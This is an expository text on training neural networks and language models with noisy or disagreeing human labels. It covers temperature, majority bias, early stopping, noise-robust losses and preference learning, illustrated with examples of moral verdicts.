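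Rolnick and colleagues' experiments kept their networks in the first condition by reusing the same images many times with different labels, which no network can fully reproduce. To check whether this mattered, they used different images for the random labels in one experiment and got almost the same accuracy. The networks in that experiment could in principle have memorized every label, so training probably ended before they did.

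Some interpolating networks do better than a sampler. *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) proves for a simple task that overfitting gradually changes from tempered to benign as the number of input dimensions grows. When inputs have many dimensions, a network can fit an exception without much effect on its predictions for nearby inputs. Mallinar and colleagues note that most proofs of benign overfitting require more dimensions than examples, while in practice engineers add examples to a task whose dimensions are fixed. Descriptions of moral situations vary in many ways, so it is hard to predict whether overfitting on them would be tempered or benign.

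Engineers can also recover the majority verdict after interpolation by training several networks and taking a majority vote. If each network acts like an independent draw from the labels, five networks that each output "wrong" with probability 0.8 will produce a majority for "wrong" 94% of the time. Nakkiran and Bansal observed that such ensembles come much closer to the best possible classifier than the individual networks do. The 94% figure depends on independence, and networks trained on the same mislabelled accounts may all learn the same exceptions.

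### Turning probabilities into answers

Suppose training stops early enough that a model gives "wrong" a probability of 0.8. If engineers sample the answer, drawing it at random according to the probabilities, the model outputs "wrong" 80% of the time. If they always take the most likely answer, it outputs "wrong" every time.

Language models usually have a setting called temperature that covers the range in between. The software divides each score by the temperature τ before softmax turns the scores into probabilities. This changes a probability p_k to

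p_k^(1/τ) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/τ).

At τ = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At τ = 0.5 the formula squares them and rescales them to sum to one, so the probability of "wrong" becomes 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 94%. At τ = 0.25 it is 99.6%, and as τ approaches zero the model almost always gives its most likely answer. A temperature above one moves the probabilities closer together.

Lowering the temperature can only strengthen a preference that the model's probabilities still show. If a model has memorized its labels and wrongly gives "acceptable" a probability of 0.99 for a new account, lowering the temperature makes that mistake more likely. When 20% of the labels are random exceptions, the combinations give roughly the following results.

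| Training | Sampling at temperature 1 | Taking the likeliest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped before memorization | "Wrong" 80% of the time, and the answer to one account can change when someone asks again | "Wrong" for nearly every account |
| Continued until the model reproduces every label | "Wrong" for about 80% of new accounts, with mostly stable answers | "Wrong" for about 80% of new accounts, with stable answers |

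Always choosing the most likely answer also predicts individual annotators better than sampling does. If 80% of annotators say "wrong", a model that always outputs "wrong" matches a randomly chosen annotator 80% of the time. A model that samples its answers in the same proportions matches that annotator only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, because it sometimes outputs "acceptable" when the annotator said "wrong". Its 32% disagreement rate is the same number that Harel and colleagues obtained for their smallest networks.

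Sampling preserves the proportions of opinion over many answers, but each user sees only one answer. Two people who describe the same act may get opposite verdicts, and neither verdict shows that people disagree. If the split reflects sincere views, the model can output the 0.8 instead of a single verdict.

### How a majority bias becomes universal

Suppose annotators excuse a broken promise 60% of the time when it was made to a foreigner and 20% of the time otherwise. A model that has learned both proportions exactly and samples its answers at a temperature of 1 will show the same bias as the annotators, a difference of 40 percentage points. At a temperature of 0.5, it excuses 69% of the promises broken to foreigners and 6% of the others. If it always gives its most likely answer, it reproduces only the majority verdicts, excusing every promise broken to a foreigner and none of the others.

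If annotators excuse only 45% of the promises broken to foreigners, the most likely answer is "wrong" no matter who was promised, and the bias disappears instead. Taking the most likely answer therefore removes a bias that affects fewer than half of the verdicts on a kind of case, but extends it to all of them if it affects more than half. A consistent model may apply the annotators' bias in every such case or in none, and its consistency isn't enough to tell which.

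Dong, Schein and colleagues (2024) proved in *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction* that taking the most likely label for each case can exaggerate the majority even when the model's probabilities are correct. The effect is closely tied to how uncertain those probabilities are, and disappears only if the model identifies every case perfectly.

They also measured it in a commercial file of American voters. The company that produces the file predicts each voter's race from details such as name and address, then records the most likely category. In North Carolina, the share of voters it recorded as African American was 28.2% lower than the share who describe themselves that way. Inaccurate probabilities accounted for 16.3 points of the shortfall, and recording only the most likely category accounted for the other 11.9. Recording only the most likely category reduced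 the count of voters of colour in 48 of the 50 states.

Dong and colleagues propose choosing all the labels together, so that their totals match the model's probabilities. If two voters each have a 50% chance of belonging to either of two groups, the method can assign one voter to each. In their tests this removed the bias with almost no loss of individual accuracy. The method is better suited to counting voters than to making moral judgments, where it would mean excusing one of two similar acts and condemning the other to match the totals.

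Models can also amplify a bias before anyone chooses an output. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) defines amplification as making certain predictions for a group more often than the training data would suggest. In its controlled experiments, amplification varied greatly during training and was related to the model's size, accuracy and overconfidence and to the amount of data. It occurred mainly when the group was easier to recognise than the correct answer. Moral accounts could easily meet that condition, since the word "foreigner" is easier to detect than whether a promise was binding.

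Stopping early can also hurt a small group whose cases need a different rule. Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, analyse training on a majority and a minority with different characteristics. Under their assumptions, the model at first tends to learn only the majority's traits, and they prove a minimum amount of further training that it needs to learn the minority's. An engineer who stops early to avoid random errors may therefore stop before the model has learned why one group's cases deserve a different verdict. (Some training objectives also push a model towards the majority answer, whatever its temperature.)

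### Models that outplay their teachers

When the majority is usually right, sampling at a low temperature can make a model better than the people it learned from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang and colleagues tested this with chess, where skill is measurable. They trained models with 50 million parameters to predict the next move in human games from Lichess. The training data contained only the written moves, not the board or the rules. They trained separate models on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500.

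At a temperature of 0.001, the model trained on players rated up to 1000 and the one trained on players rated up to 1300 both played at around 1500. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 500 points above an opponent should score about 95%. At a temperature of 1, neither model played better than the best players it was trained on, as the theory predicts for a model that imitates the average of those players.

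The researchers attribute the improvement to how weak players lose. These players often make reasonable moves and then a serious blunder, but they blunder in different ways. The sensible move can therefore be the most common one in a position even if every player goes wrong somewhere. Lowering the temperature of the model trained on the weakest players from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of its moves that matched the first choice of Stockfish, a strong chess program, from 22.6% to 29.6%. By Stockfish's estimate, the chance of winning rose by only 2.15 percentage points per position on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. Most of the gain apparently comes from avoiding a few decisive blunders.

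The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues think this is because stronger players make less varied moves. They say a 1000-rated player is like a noisy 1500-rated one, but a 1500-rated player is not like a noisy 2000-rated one. They found that stronger players' moves varied less in common positions, which fits this explanation. But the model is small and never sees the board, so it might also have reached its own limit at around 1500. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of variety.

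The moral counterpart of a blunder in chess is a careless verdict by someone who usually judges well. In chess, wins and losses help show whether the most common move is a good one, but a moral dataset contains only the verdicts, with no separate record of whether they were right.

Abreu and colleagues call this kind of improvement "skill denoising", and they require the teachers' errors to be uncorrelated. Their model, trained on a hundred simulated experts, exceeded 80% accuracy only at a low temperature, and at temperature 1 it was about as accurate as one expert. The experts' wrong answers were scattered, so the correct one was usually the most common. Krestnikov found a similar advantage for scattered errors in mathematics, where models that always chose the most likely next symbol solved 53% of problems after training on random errors and 36% after training on errors from a single false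 rule. Wrong answers cannot scatter when only two verdicts are possible, because each question then has only one wrong answer.

Abreu and colleagues describe two ways a model can outperform the people who wrote its training data, even when those people share misconceptions. The first, "skill selection", relies on people writing more about subjects they understand. The correct answer can then dominate the data on each subject, even if most people would get it wrong when asked. In one experiment, each simulated expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts but mostly wrote about those, and with enough experts the model's accuracy was almost perfect. In the second, "skill generalization", the model combines facts that no single expert knows, which was harder. On questions that required facts from two different experts, the model got 34% right, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut. It got more than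 60% right when it wrote out the intermediate step.

Skill selection depends on people being able to skip cases. Paid annotators usually judge whatever cases they receive, so someone who knows nothing about medical consent contributes as many verdicts on it as a nurse does. Forum users choose which stories to answer, so knowledge can influence who replies, but so can anger and personal grievance.

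## Early stopping and noise-robust losses

A network trained on 800 "wrong" labels and 200 random "acceptable" ones predicts "wrong" for part of its training, then starts to reproduce the "acceptable" labels. Engineers can try to end training before that happens, which is called early stopping, or change the loss so that labels to which the network assigns low probability have less influence.

### Choosing the moment

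In early stopping, the engineer usually sets aside some labelled examples as a validation set and trains the network on the rest. After each pass through the training data, the engineer measures the network's accuracy on the validation set and saves a copy of the parameters. When the accuracy has not improved for, say, ten passes, the engineer ends training and keeps the copy with the highest accuracy.

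The validation labels come from the same annotators as the training labels and contain the same kinds of error. Symmetric noise does little harm here because it shrinks the differences between accuracy scores but keeps their order. With two labels and 20% noise, a network that is right 95% of the time scores 77% on the noisy labels, and one that is right 85% of the time scores 71%. A large enough validation set can still be used to identify the best checkpoint. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, corrupted their validation labels along with their training labels and still used them to choose when to stop training.

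Learning patterned errors, however, can raise a network's validation score. If annotators excuse promises broken to foreigners, the network scores better when it learns to do the same, and the best-scoring copy will be one that has learned the prejudice. Only labels free of the prejudice would reveal this. Several of the methods described in *A Survey on Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (Cordeiro and Carneiro, 2020) rely on a small validation set with clean labels. An engineer can get such a set for photographs by having someone carefully check a few hundred images, but for moral verdicts someone would first have to decide which verdicts are correct, and the people chosen to do that might share the prejudice.

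Early stopping also ends learning on every example at once, which is a problem because a network may memorize some careless verdicts on ordinary promises before it learns how to treat a rare kind of emergency. Zhang and Sabuncu's results on CIFAR-10 suggest how much this can reduce accuracy. With 40% symmetric noise, a network trained with cross-entropy and stopped at its best validation score classified 81.9% of new images correctly. A network trained with a different loss and the same stopping rule classified 87.1% correctly.

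### Stopping without trusted labels

Some methods look for signs of memorization in the training process itself. Forouzesh, Sedghi and Thiran (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization*, give random labels to a small batch of inputs. At regular points in training, they take a copy of the network, train it for one step on this batch, and measure how far its loss on the batch falls. They then discard the copy. The average fall up to time t is the network's susceptibility,

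ζ(t) = (1/t) Σ (loss before the step − loss after the step).

Random labels share no pattern, so a network can fit them only by memorizing. A large fall therefore means that the network memorizes easily.

The idea came from comparing two copies of one image network, one trained on correct labels and the other on labels with 50% noise. Forouzesh and colleagues then trained each copy on a single photograph of a deer labelled "cat". The copy trained on correct labels took 99 steps to give the wrong label, while the other took two. Across many kinds of network trained on CIFAR-10 with 50% noise, susceptibility correlated at 0.88 with the share of wrong labels the network had memorized. The researchers then selected networks that combined low susceptibility with high accuracy on the noisy training labels. These averaged 76.2% accuracy on new images, compared with 77.9% for networks selected using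 the true labels.

Yuan (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Training of Deep Neural Networks via Principled Stopping Strategies*, instead uses forgetting to decide when to stop training. Networks often forget training examples, classifying them correctly on one pass and incorrectly on a later one. Yuan found that the overall pattern of forgetting changes distinctively when a network begins to fit mislabelled examples in large numbers, and proposes stopping when that change appears.

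Neither signal is likely to reveal a prejudice. A network that has learned to excuse promises broken to foreigners has learned a rule that covers many examples, so it may resist random labels as well as a fair network. Nothing in particular would make it forget those examples, either. The methods can replace trusted labels when the errors look random, but a noisy validation set also works reasonably well in that case. Their practical advantage is that the engineer doesn't have to hold back any labels.

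### When the error falls twice

The usual stopping rule assumes that the error on new cases falls and then rises. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, trained large image networks for much longer than usual and found that the error could fall, rise and then fall again. This pattern, which they called epoch-wise double descent, was most pronounced when they had added label noise. In medium-sized networks the error only fell and then rose, and early stopping worked as expected.

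In their account, the error peaks around the point where a network can only just fit all its training labels. A function that barely fits the wrong labels has to distort its outputs for many other inputs. With more training, the network can find a function that fits the same labels with less distortion around them.

Heckel and Yilmaz (2020) proposed another explanation in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*. Different parts of a network learn at different speeds, and each has its own best moment to stop. The network's error curve is the sum of the parts' error curves, so it can have two low points. When Heckel and Yilmaz adjusted the step sizes so that these moments coincided, the second fall in error disappeared and early stopping worked better.

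An engineer who stops training after ten passes without improvement may never see the second fall in error. This matters only if the second low point is lower than the first, which the engineer can't find out without training past the peak. The second fall also doesn't clean the training labels. After it, the network still classifies the mislabelled airport promise as "acceptable", although it may now classify more of the promises that resemble it as "wrong".

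### Models that see each text once

Developers first train a language model on an enormous body of text, most of which it sees about once. At almost every step, they therefore measure its loss on text that is new to it. No gap opens between its loss on old and new examples, and there is no late phase in which it trains again on the exceptions. A careless judgment in one forum comment changes the parameters slightly, and the model doesn't train on it again unless the comment was widely copied. Stopping earlier would mostly mean training on less text, so the model would learn fewer rare patterns as well as fewer rare errors.

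The memorization phase can return when developers fine-tune the model (train it further on a smaller dataset) for several passes over the data. Stopping after one pass is a simple form of early stopping that needs no trusted labels.

Wrong labels still do harm in a single pass, even if the model memorizes none of the labels, because they cancel part of the gradient from the correct ones. With two possible labels and 40% noise, the initial gradient towards a shared pattern is a fifth of what it would be with clean labels. The data may therefore run out before the model has learned the pattern, and stopping sooner would make that more likely.

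### A loss that symmetric noise leaves unchanged

With a noise-robust loss, the stopping point doesn't have to be chosen as precisely. In *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017) showed which losses are minimized by the same classifier with and without symmetric label noise.

Write ℓ(p, k) for the loss when the network outputs the probabilities p and the given label is k. The loss is symmetric if its sum over all K possible labels is a constant, whatever the network outputs:

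ℓ(p, 1) + ℓ(p, 2) + … + ℓ(p, K) = C.

Suppose the reference label of an example is y. With symmetric noise at rate δ, the expected loss on the noisy label is

(1 − δ) ℓ(p, y) + [δ/(K − 1)] × (sum of the losses for all the other labels).

For a symmetric loss, the sum in the second term is C − ℓ(p, y). Substituting this and collecting terms gives

[1 − δK/(K − 1)] ℓ(p, y) + δC/(K − 1).

The second term does not depend on the network. The first is the loss on the reference label multiplied by a constant, which is positive as long as δ is below (K − 1)/K. The noise therefore rescales and shifts the expected loss, so the network that minimizes it on clean labels also minimizes it on noisy ones. The limit on δ is the same as in the theorem of Priebe and colleagues, 50% for two labels and 90% for ten.

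Mean absolute error meets this condition. It adds up the absolute differences between the network's probabilities and the label's encoding, which is 1 for the labeled class and 0 for the others. If the network gives the labeled class probability p_k, it is off by 1 − p_k on that class and by a total of 1 − p_k on the others, so the loss is 2 − 2p_k. Because the probabilities sum to one, the losses for all K possible labels sum to 2K − 2 for every output.

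Cross-entropy does not qualify, because the sum of its losses over all labels depends on the network's output. With two labels, the losses sum to 2 bits for an output of (0.5, 0.5) and about 6.7 bits for (0.99, 0.01). Nearly all of the 6.7 bits come from the label with probability 0.01. Noisy labels therefore add a penalty that grows without limit as the network becomes more confident.

The result is weaker for other kinds of noise. If the noise rate varies between inputs but stays below the limit everywhere, and errors are still spread evenly over the wrong labels, Ghosh and colleagues can guarantee the same solution as with clean labels only if some network achieves zero loss on the clean labels. Otherwise, they prove an upper bound on the clean loss. With two labels and a noise rate of up to 40% on the hardest inputs, training on noisy labels could give a clean loss up to five times the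 lowest achievable.

In experiments, label noise reduced accuracy much less with absolute error than with cross-entropy. Of the six datasets, the closest to a set of moral verdicts was a collection of positive and negative film reviews. On these reviews, both losses gave an accuracy of about 88% with clean labels. With 30% of the labels flipped, cross-entropy gave 65% and absolute error 74%. On handwritten digits with 60% noise, the figures were 59% and 98%.

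The theorem does not fully explain these results, because it concerns the average loss over unlimited data. On a finite training set of differing accounts, a large network can bring either loss close to zero by memorizing every label, right or wrong. Some of the practical success of absolute error must therefore come from how it changes the way training proceeds.

### How much a doubted label counts

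Under cross-entropy, a training label with predicted probability p pushes its own score up with strength 1 − p. Under absolute error, the strength is p(1 − p), ignoring a constant factor of 2. The extra factor of p weakens the push from labels to which the network assigns low probability. Once a network trained with absolute error has learned that breaking promises is wrong, a stray label calling it "acceptable" has little effect.

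But absolute error also slows the learning of correct labels, because when there are many classes, an untrained network assigns a low probability to every label. With a hundred classes, each label starts with a probability of about 0.01 and has about a hundredth of the influence it would have under cross-entropy. Zhang and Sabuncu trained networks with clean labels on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes. Accuracy with absolute error peaked at 38.3% in 2,000 passes through the data, while cross-entropy reached 39.9% after seven. With only two labels, the starting probability is 0.5, which may be why absolute error didn't slow learning on the film reviews.

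Zhang and Sabuncu therefore proposed a compromise, generalized cross-entropy:

(1 − p^q) / q, with q between 0 and 1.

As q approaches 0 this becomes ordinary cross-entropy, and at q = 1 it is half the absolute error. Its gradient is that of cross-entropy multiplied by p^q, so q sets how strongly the loss discounts improbable labels:

| Probability of the given label | Weight under cross-entropy | Weight at q = 0.7 | Weight under absolute error |
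|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

They used q = 0.7 in most of their experiments. On CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise, this gave the 87.1% mentioned above, while absolute error gave 67.0%. Larger values of q delayed memorization and sometimes prevented it throughout training, but lowered accuracy on clean data.

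The advantage disappeared when the errors were less random. When Zhang and Sabuncu relabelled 40% of the images in certain classes as a similar class, such as swapping cats and dogs, generalized cross-entropy reached 76.7% accuracy, compared with 80.1% for ordinary cross-entropy. They suggest that the network may have been confident about some of the wrong labels, and generalized cross-entropy gives nearly full weight to labels the network predicts confidently.

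### Majority rule inside the loss

Applied to the ten identical accounts, eight labelled "wrong" and two "acceptable", these losses lead to different answers. If p is the network's probability for "wrong", cross-entropy settles at p = 0.8, as before. The average absolute error is

0.8 × (2 − 2p) + 0.2 × 2p = 1.6 − 1.2p,

which keeps falling until p = 1. The two dissenting labels slow the climb, but they never stop it.

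Generalized cross-entropy falls between the two. If a share s_k of the annotators gives label k, the best output for k is proportional to s_k^(1/(1 − q)), which is the formula for temperature with τ = 1 − q. On identical accounts, training with q = 0.7 therefore has the same effect as training with cross-entropy and then lowering the temperature to 0.3. A label given by 80% of the annotators gets a probability of 99%.

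Any symmetric loss for two labels behaves like absolute error on the ten accounts. Its average over eight "wrong" labels and two "acceptable" ones is, by the derivation above, a rescaled and shifted version of its value for ten "wrong" labels. Both sets of labels therefore have the same best output, as does a six-to-four split. Symmetry makes the loss both robust to noise and insensitive to this disagreement. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) gives a general method for making other losses symmetric, and with two labels the resulting losses will share this insensitivity.

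An engineer who chooses a loss such as absolute error is in effect adopting majority rule. This is appropriate if the two dissenters chose their labels by mistake, but if they meant them, the model's output hides a real disagreement. When fifteen forum users split eight to seven over a post whose author kept quiet about a cheating friend, absolute error would train a model to make the same prediction as if all fifteen had agreed.

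When a noise-robust loss drives a model's output to 1, no one can recover the split between labelers afterwards, because the output is the same whether the vote was eight to seven or fifteen to zero. With a model trained with cross-entropy, an engineer who lowers the temperature can raise it again. Cross-entropy with early stopping is therefore the better choice for a model that should show how divided people are, since before memorization it gives "wrong" a probability near 0.8.

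### Holding the network to its early answers

Liu and colleagues designed early-learning regularization to make use of the phase in which a network gives correct answers even for mislabelled examples. The method keeps a running average t of the network's past outputs for each training example, and adds a term to the cross-entropy loss:

λ log(1 − ⟨p, t⟩), averaged over the examples.

Here ⟨p, t⟩ is the sum over all labels of the current probability times its running average. It is large when the network keeps assigning high probability to the same label. The logarithm then becomes strongly negative, which lowers the loss, so training encourages the network to keep predicting that label. The coefficient λ sets the strength of this effect.

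Someone carelessly labelled the airport promise "acceptable". Suppose the network has given "wrong" a probability of 0.8 for long enough that t is also 0.8. Cross-entropy pushes the score for "wrong" down with a strength of 0.8, and the added term pushes it up with a strength of 0.3λ. If λ is 3, the upward push is 0.9, slightly more than enough to cancel the effect of the careless label. For an account correctly labelled "wrong", cross-entropy pushes the score up by only 0.2, and the added term raises this to 1.1. Correct labels therefore keep their influence after the network has learned them, instead of losing it to the exceptions.

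On CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise, the method reached 89.2%, compared with 87.1% for generalized cross-entropy and 81.9% for cross-entropy. With 80% noise it reached 73.9%, against 64.1% and 53.8%. It also did well when 40% of the labels in certain classes went to a similar class, with 90.1%. The gain was smaller on a million photographs of clothes from shopping websites, whose labels came from the surrounding text. There it raised accuracy from 69.1% to 72.9%. (Early stopping also has little effect on labels from the web.)

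The method treats the network's early answers as more reliable than the labels, which is reasonable if most labels of each kind are right. If most annotators overlooked the injured cyclist, the early answer repeats their mistake, and the added term keeps the network from learning from the two people who read the whole account. The method also doesn't preserve disagreement between annotators. With λ = 3, the output for the ten identical accounts would rise past 0.8 towards 1, since the reward for repeating "wrong" outweighs the two dissenting labels.

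### Discarding the labels that fit badly

A more drastic approach is to remove suspect labels from training. Mislabelled examples tend to have a high loss during early learning, so many methods train only on low-loss examples, a technique called the small-loss trick. Co-teaching, a well-known version, trains two networks side by side, and each selects the low-loss examples in every batch for the other to train on. In a comparison by Liu and colleagues, a later version of Co-teaching reached 85.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric noise, compared with 79.4% for cross-entropy.

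Zhang and Sabuncu built a similar selection into their loss. Their truncated version ignores any example whose given label has a probability below a threshold of 0.5. With two classes, this removes exactly the labels that contradict the network's current answer. With ten classes, it can also exclude a label that the network considers the most likely, for instance at a probability of 0.4. Early in training the threshold would exclude most of the data, so on CIFAR-10 they trained on every example for the first 40 passes.

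According to Cordeiro and Carneiro, the main problem with the trick is that difficult examples with correct labels can look mislabelled, while some wrong labels look clean. Liu and colleagues add that the examples it keeps tend to be easy ones, from which the network has little left to learn. In *ChronoSelect*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) try to separate difficult examples from mislabelled ones by their training history. If the loss on an example has fallen steadily and the network gives the same answer for two altered versions of the image, the method counts the label as clean. If the loss has fallen steadily but the answers differ, it treats the example as borderline and applies generalized cross-entropy. If the loss has not fallen steadily, it ignores the label and uses only the image.

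A label on a close call between two patients who need a kidney might end up among the borderline cases and keep some influence. A sincere minority judgment on a clear case would probably lose its influence, because its loss rises as the network learns the majority's view, just as the loss on an accidental labeling error does.

Discarding high-loss labels can remove a larger share of a minority's verdicts than of everyone else's. Suppose a tenth of the annotators belong to a community with stricter views on family duty, and their considered verdict differs from the majority's on 40% of the cases. All annotators mistakenly give the opposite of their intended verdict 5% of the time. Of 1,000 labels, the other annotators supply 900, 45 of which contradict the majority view by mistake. The community supplies 100, 41 of which contradict it, 38 sincerely and 3 by mistake. If a network has learned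 the majority view on every case, these 86 labels will have the highest losses. If the engineer discards them, the community loses 41% of its verdicts and everyone else loses 5%.

The remaining labels are unanimous, so a model trained on them will look very accurate when the engineer tests it on labels filtered the same way. Checking how many of each annotator's labels the filter removed would expose the problem, if the dataset records who gave which label.

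### Robust losses for human preferences

Developers of language models often ask annotators to compare two responses to the same request and choose the better one, instead of judging each response alone. The Bradley-Terry model, the standard model of such choices, assigns each response a reward r and gives the first response a probability σ(r₁ − r₂) of being preferred, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Each comparison is thus an example with two possible labels, and an annotator who picks the worse response has flipped the label.

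A popular method called direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains the language model on these comparisons without a separate reward model. It defines the reward of a response as

r = β log [π(response) / π_ref(response)],

where π is the probability that the model gives to the response, π_ref is the probability before this training, and β is a constant. It then minimizes the cross-entropy of the annotators' choices.

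Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, replaced the cross-entropy with symmetric losses. One of these, the sigmoid loss, equals one minus the probability of the annotator's choice, which is half the absolute error. They proved that minimizing a symmetric loss ranks the responses correctly despite noise if data is unlimited and the error rates are below 50% and do not depend on the content of the responses. They also point out that no symmetric loss recovers the size of the difference in reward, so a model trained this way can learn which response most people prefer but not by how much.

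They tested this on a language model with 3 billion parameters, using 20,000 comparisons from each of two public datasets and flipping up to 40% of them at random. Another language model then judged how often the trained model's responses beat reference responses:

| Dataset and method | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH, DPO | 84.5% | 81.8% | 79.6% |
| Anthropic HH, sigmoid loss | 85.8% | 84.4% | 82.1% |
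| UltraFeedback, DPO | 60.3% | 58.3% | 55.5% |
| UltraFeedback, sigmoid loss | 63.3% | 63.5% | 60.7% |

The sigmoid loss did better throughout, even before any flips were added, so either the original comparisons contained errors or the loss suits the task for some other reason. Its lead grew by only about one to two percentage points when noise was added.

Each stage of this training used a single pass over the data, so there was little opportunity for memorization. In a simpler test, Nishimori and colleagues trained image networks for a hundred passes on 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits to learn which digit was larger. With 30% of the labels flipped, accuracy was 66% with the ordinary loss and 81% with the sigmoid loss. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but one would expect this larger gap if robust losses help mainly by preventing memorization.

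Real annotators probably make more mistakes on some comparisons than on others. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, therefore estimate a separate probability of error, ε, for each comparison. The estimate can draw on the length of the responses, how predictable the model finds them, and the difference between their rewards. If p is the model's probability for the annotator's choice before any error, the loss is

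−log [(1 − ε) p + ε (1 − p)].

With p = 0.5, DPO pushes the model towards the annotator's choice with a strength of 0.5. The new loss reduces this to 0.3 at ε = 0.2 and to zero at ε = 0.5. At ε = 0.7 the strength is −0.2, so the model learns to prefer the response the annotator rejected.

Xu and colleagues flipped exactly those comparisons whose features put them above a threshold, so the errors depended on the features. These flips did far more damage than random ones. On UltraFeedback, with 40% of the comparisons flipped, a one-billion-parameter model trained with DPO picked the better response 51.9% of the time, barely better than chance. A method whose loss mixes cross-entropy with the sigmoid loss reached only 54.1%, although the same mixture had coped well with random flips in Nishimori and colleagues' experiments. The new method reached 70.8%, close to its 73.1% without added flips.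 With an 8-billion-parameter model, the new method scored 78.9% and DPO 65.0%.

These tests somewhat favoured the method, because the rule that flipped the labels had the same mathematical form as the method's model of errors. The researchers made the task harder by giving the method only the lengths of the responses.

The method also depends on Xu and colleagues' assumption that annotators share one underlying intention and that flips come from outside influences such as distraction. If annotators' choices follow a different pattern when the responses are long, they may be making more mistakes, or they may want something different from a long response. The comparisons alone could fit either explanation, and the method relies on the first. For example, accounts of broken promises that mention an emergency will tend to be longer than others. If a model has first learned that breaking promises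 is wrong, the method could treat the "acceptable" verdicts on the long accounts as flips and train the model to condemn people who broke a promise because they stopped to help someone.

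## When errors follow a pattern

In Xu and colleagues' experiments on preferences, label flips that depended on the responses did far more damage than random ones. This is a problem for the hopeful argument about moral verdicts, which depends on people's mistakes being harder to learn than their principles. Random flips are hard to learn because nothing in the input predicts them. To find out whether real mistakes are too, researchers first collected ones people made when labeling photographs.

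### Mistakes by search engines and by people

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, collected mislabeled pictures from Google's image search. They searched for 100 general categories and 196 models of car, asked three to five people to check each picture, and kept those that did not match their labels. They then replaced correct pictures in two standard training sets with these mislabeled ones, at ten noise levels from 0% to 80%. For comparison, they made training sets with symmetric noise at the same ten levels.

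The search engine's mistakes did less harm than symmetric noise. Averaged over the ten noise levels, networks trained from scratch on the cars reached a best accuracy of 77.7% with web errors and 53.8% with symmetric noise. On the general categories, the figures were 64.9% and 58.3%.

The usual remedies also helped less with web errors. With symmetric noise, accuracy peaked and then fell during training, as usual, and it fell further at higher noise levels. With web errors the fall was much smaller, and on the cars it was close to zero. Jiang and colleagues concluded that networks may not learn patterns first on web errors, in which case early stopping gains little. At 50% noise on the general categories, their own training method raised the best accuracy by 16.3 points with symmetric noise but only 2.4 points with web errors.

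A small fall in accuracy is weak evidence about the order of learning, though, because many of the wrong pictures showed things outside all the categories. If a network memorizes a picture of an empty garage as a particular model of car, that error doesn't affect how it classifies the test pictures. Accuracy would then be the same whether the network memorized such pictures early or late.

Human annotators make more damaging mistakes because they confuse particular categories with each other. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid online workers to relabel the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, with three workers for each image. In the resulting dataset, CIFAR-10N, individual labels are wrong about 18% of the time and majority votes are wrong 9% of the time. For about 240 images, all three workers chose the same wrong label. Independent errors spread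 evenly over the nine wrong classes would have produced only three or four such images, but some classes, such as trucks and cars, are easy to confuse.

The errors also depended on the individual image. Wei and colleagues sorted the images in each class into five clusters of similar pictures and found that workers gave different wrong labels to different clusters. They then generated synthetic errors that confused the classes at the same rates but fell on random images within each class. The hardest version of the dataset uses a wrong label wherever any of the three workers gave one, which makes 40% of the labels wrong. On that version, a network trained with cross-entropy reached 77.7% accuracy with the human errors and 86.7% with the synthetic ones. Networks also memorized the human errors more easily. Wei and colleagues attribute this to people mislabeling misleading images, where the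 wrong label partly fits what the picture shows.

The usual order of learning did not break down completely. Early-learning regularization, which holds a network to its early answers, did slightly better on the human errors than on the synthetic ones, so those early answers must still have been mostly right. On a version with a hundred classes, the gap for ordinary training shrank to about one point. (Some of the mistakes in that version were not really mistakes. One typical image showed a man holding a flatfish. The official label was "flatfish" and the worker had chosen "man".)

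### A whole kind of case with the wrong label

Most trucks in CIFAR-10N still have the right label, so a network can learn what a truck is. It may not learn the right label when most examples of some recognisable kind are mislabelled. *Subclass-Dominant Label Noise* (Bai, Han and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Sphynx cats, which have no whiskers. An inexperienced annotator may label most of them "dog". Such errors could be a tiny share of the dataset but nearly all of its labels for Sphynx cats.

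To test this, Bai and colleagues relabelled every aeroplane on the ground in CIFAR-10 as an automobile and left the aeroplanes in flight alone. This made only 2.7% of all labels wrong. Early stopping could not filter out these labels, because the network learned them in the first phase of training. It learned them early because the gradients from about 1,350 similar images all favoured "automobile", and no correctly labelled images of aeroplanes on the ground remained to counteract them.

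They built a larger test from CIFAR-100, whose hundred kinds of object form twenty classes of five. In each class they moved one kind to the next class, so that every whale, for instance, was labeled a fish. This made 20% of the labels wrong. The best accuracy fell from 85.2% with correct labels to 68.5%, whereas it was 72 to 73% with three other types of noise at the same rate. 68.5% is almost exactly four fifths of 85.2%, as one would expect from a network that had learned all twenty false rules and was otherwise as accurate as before.

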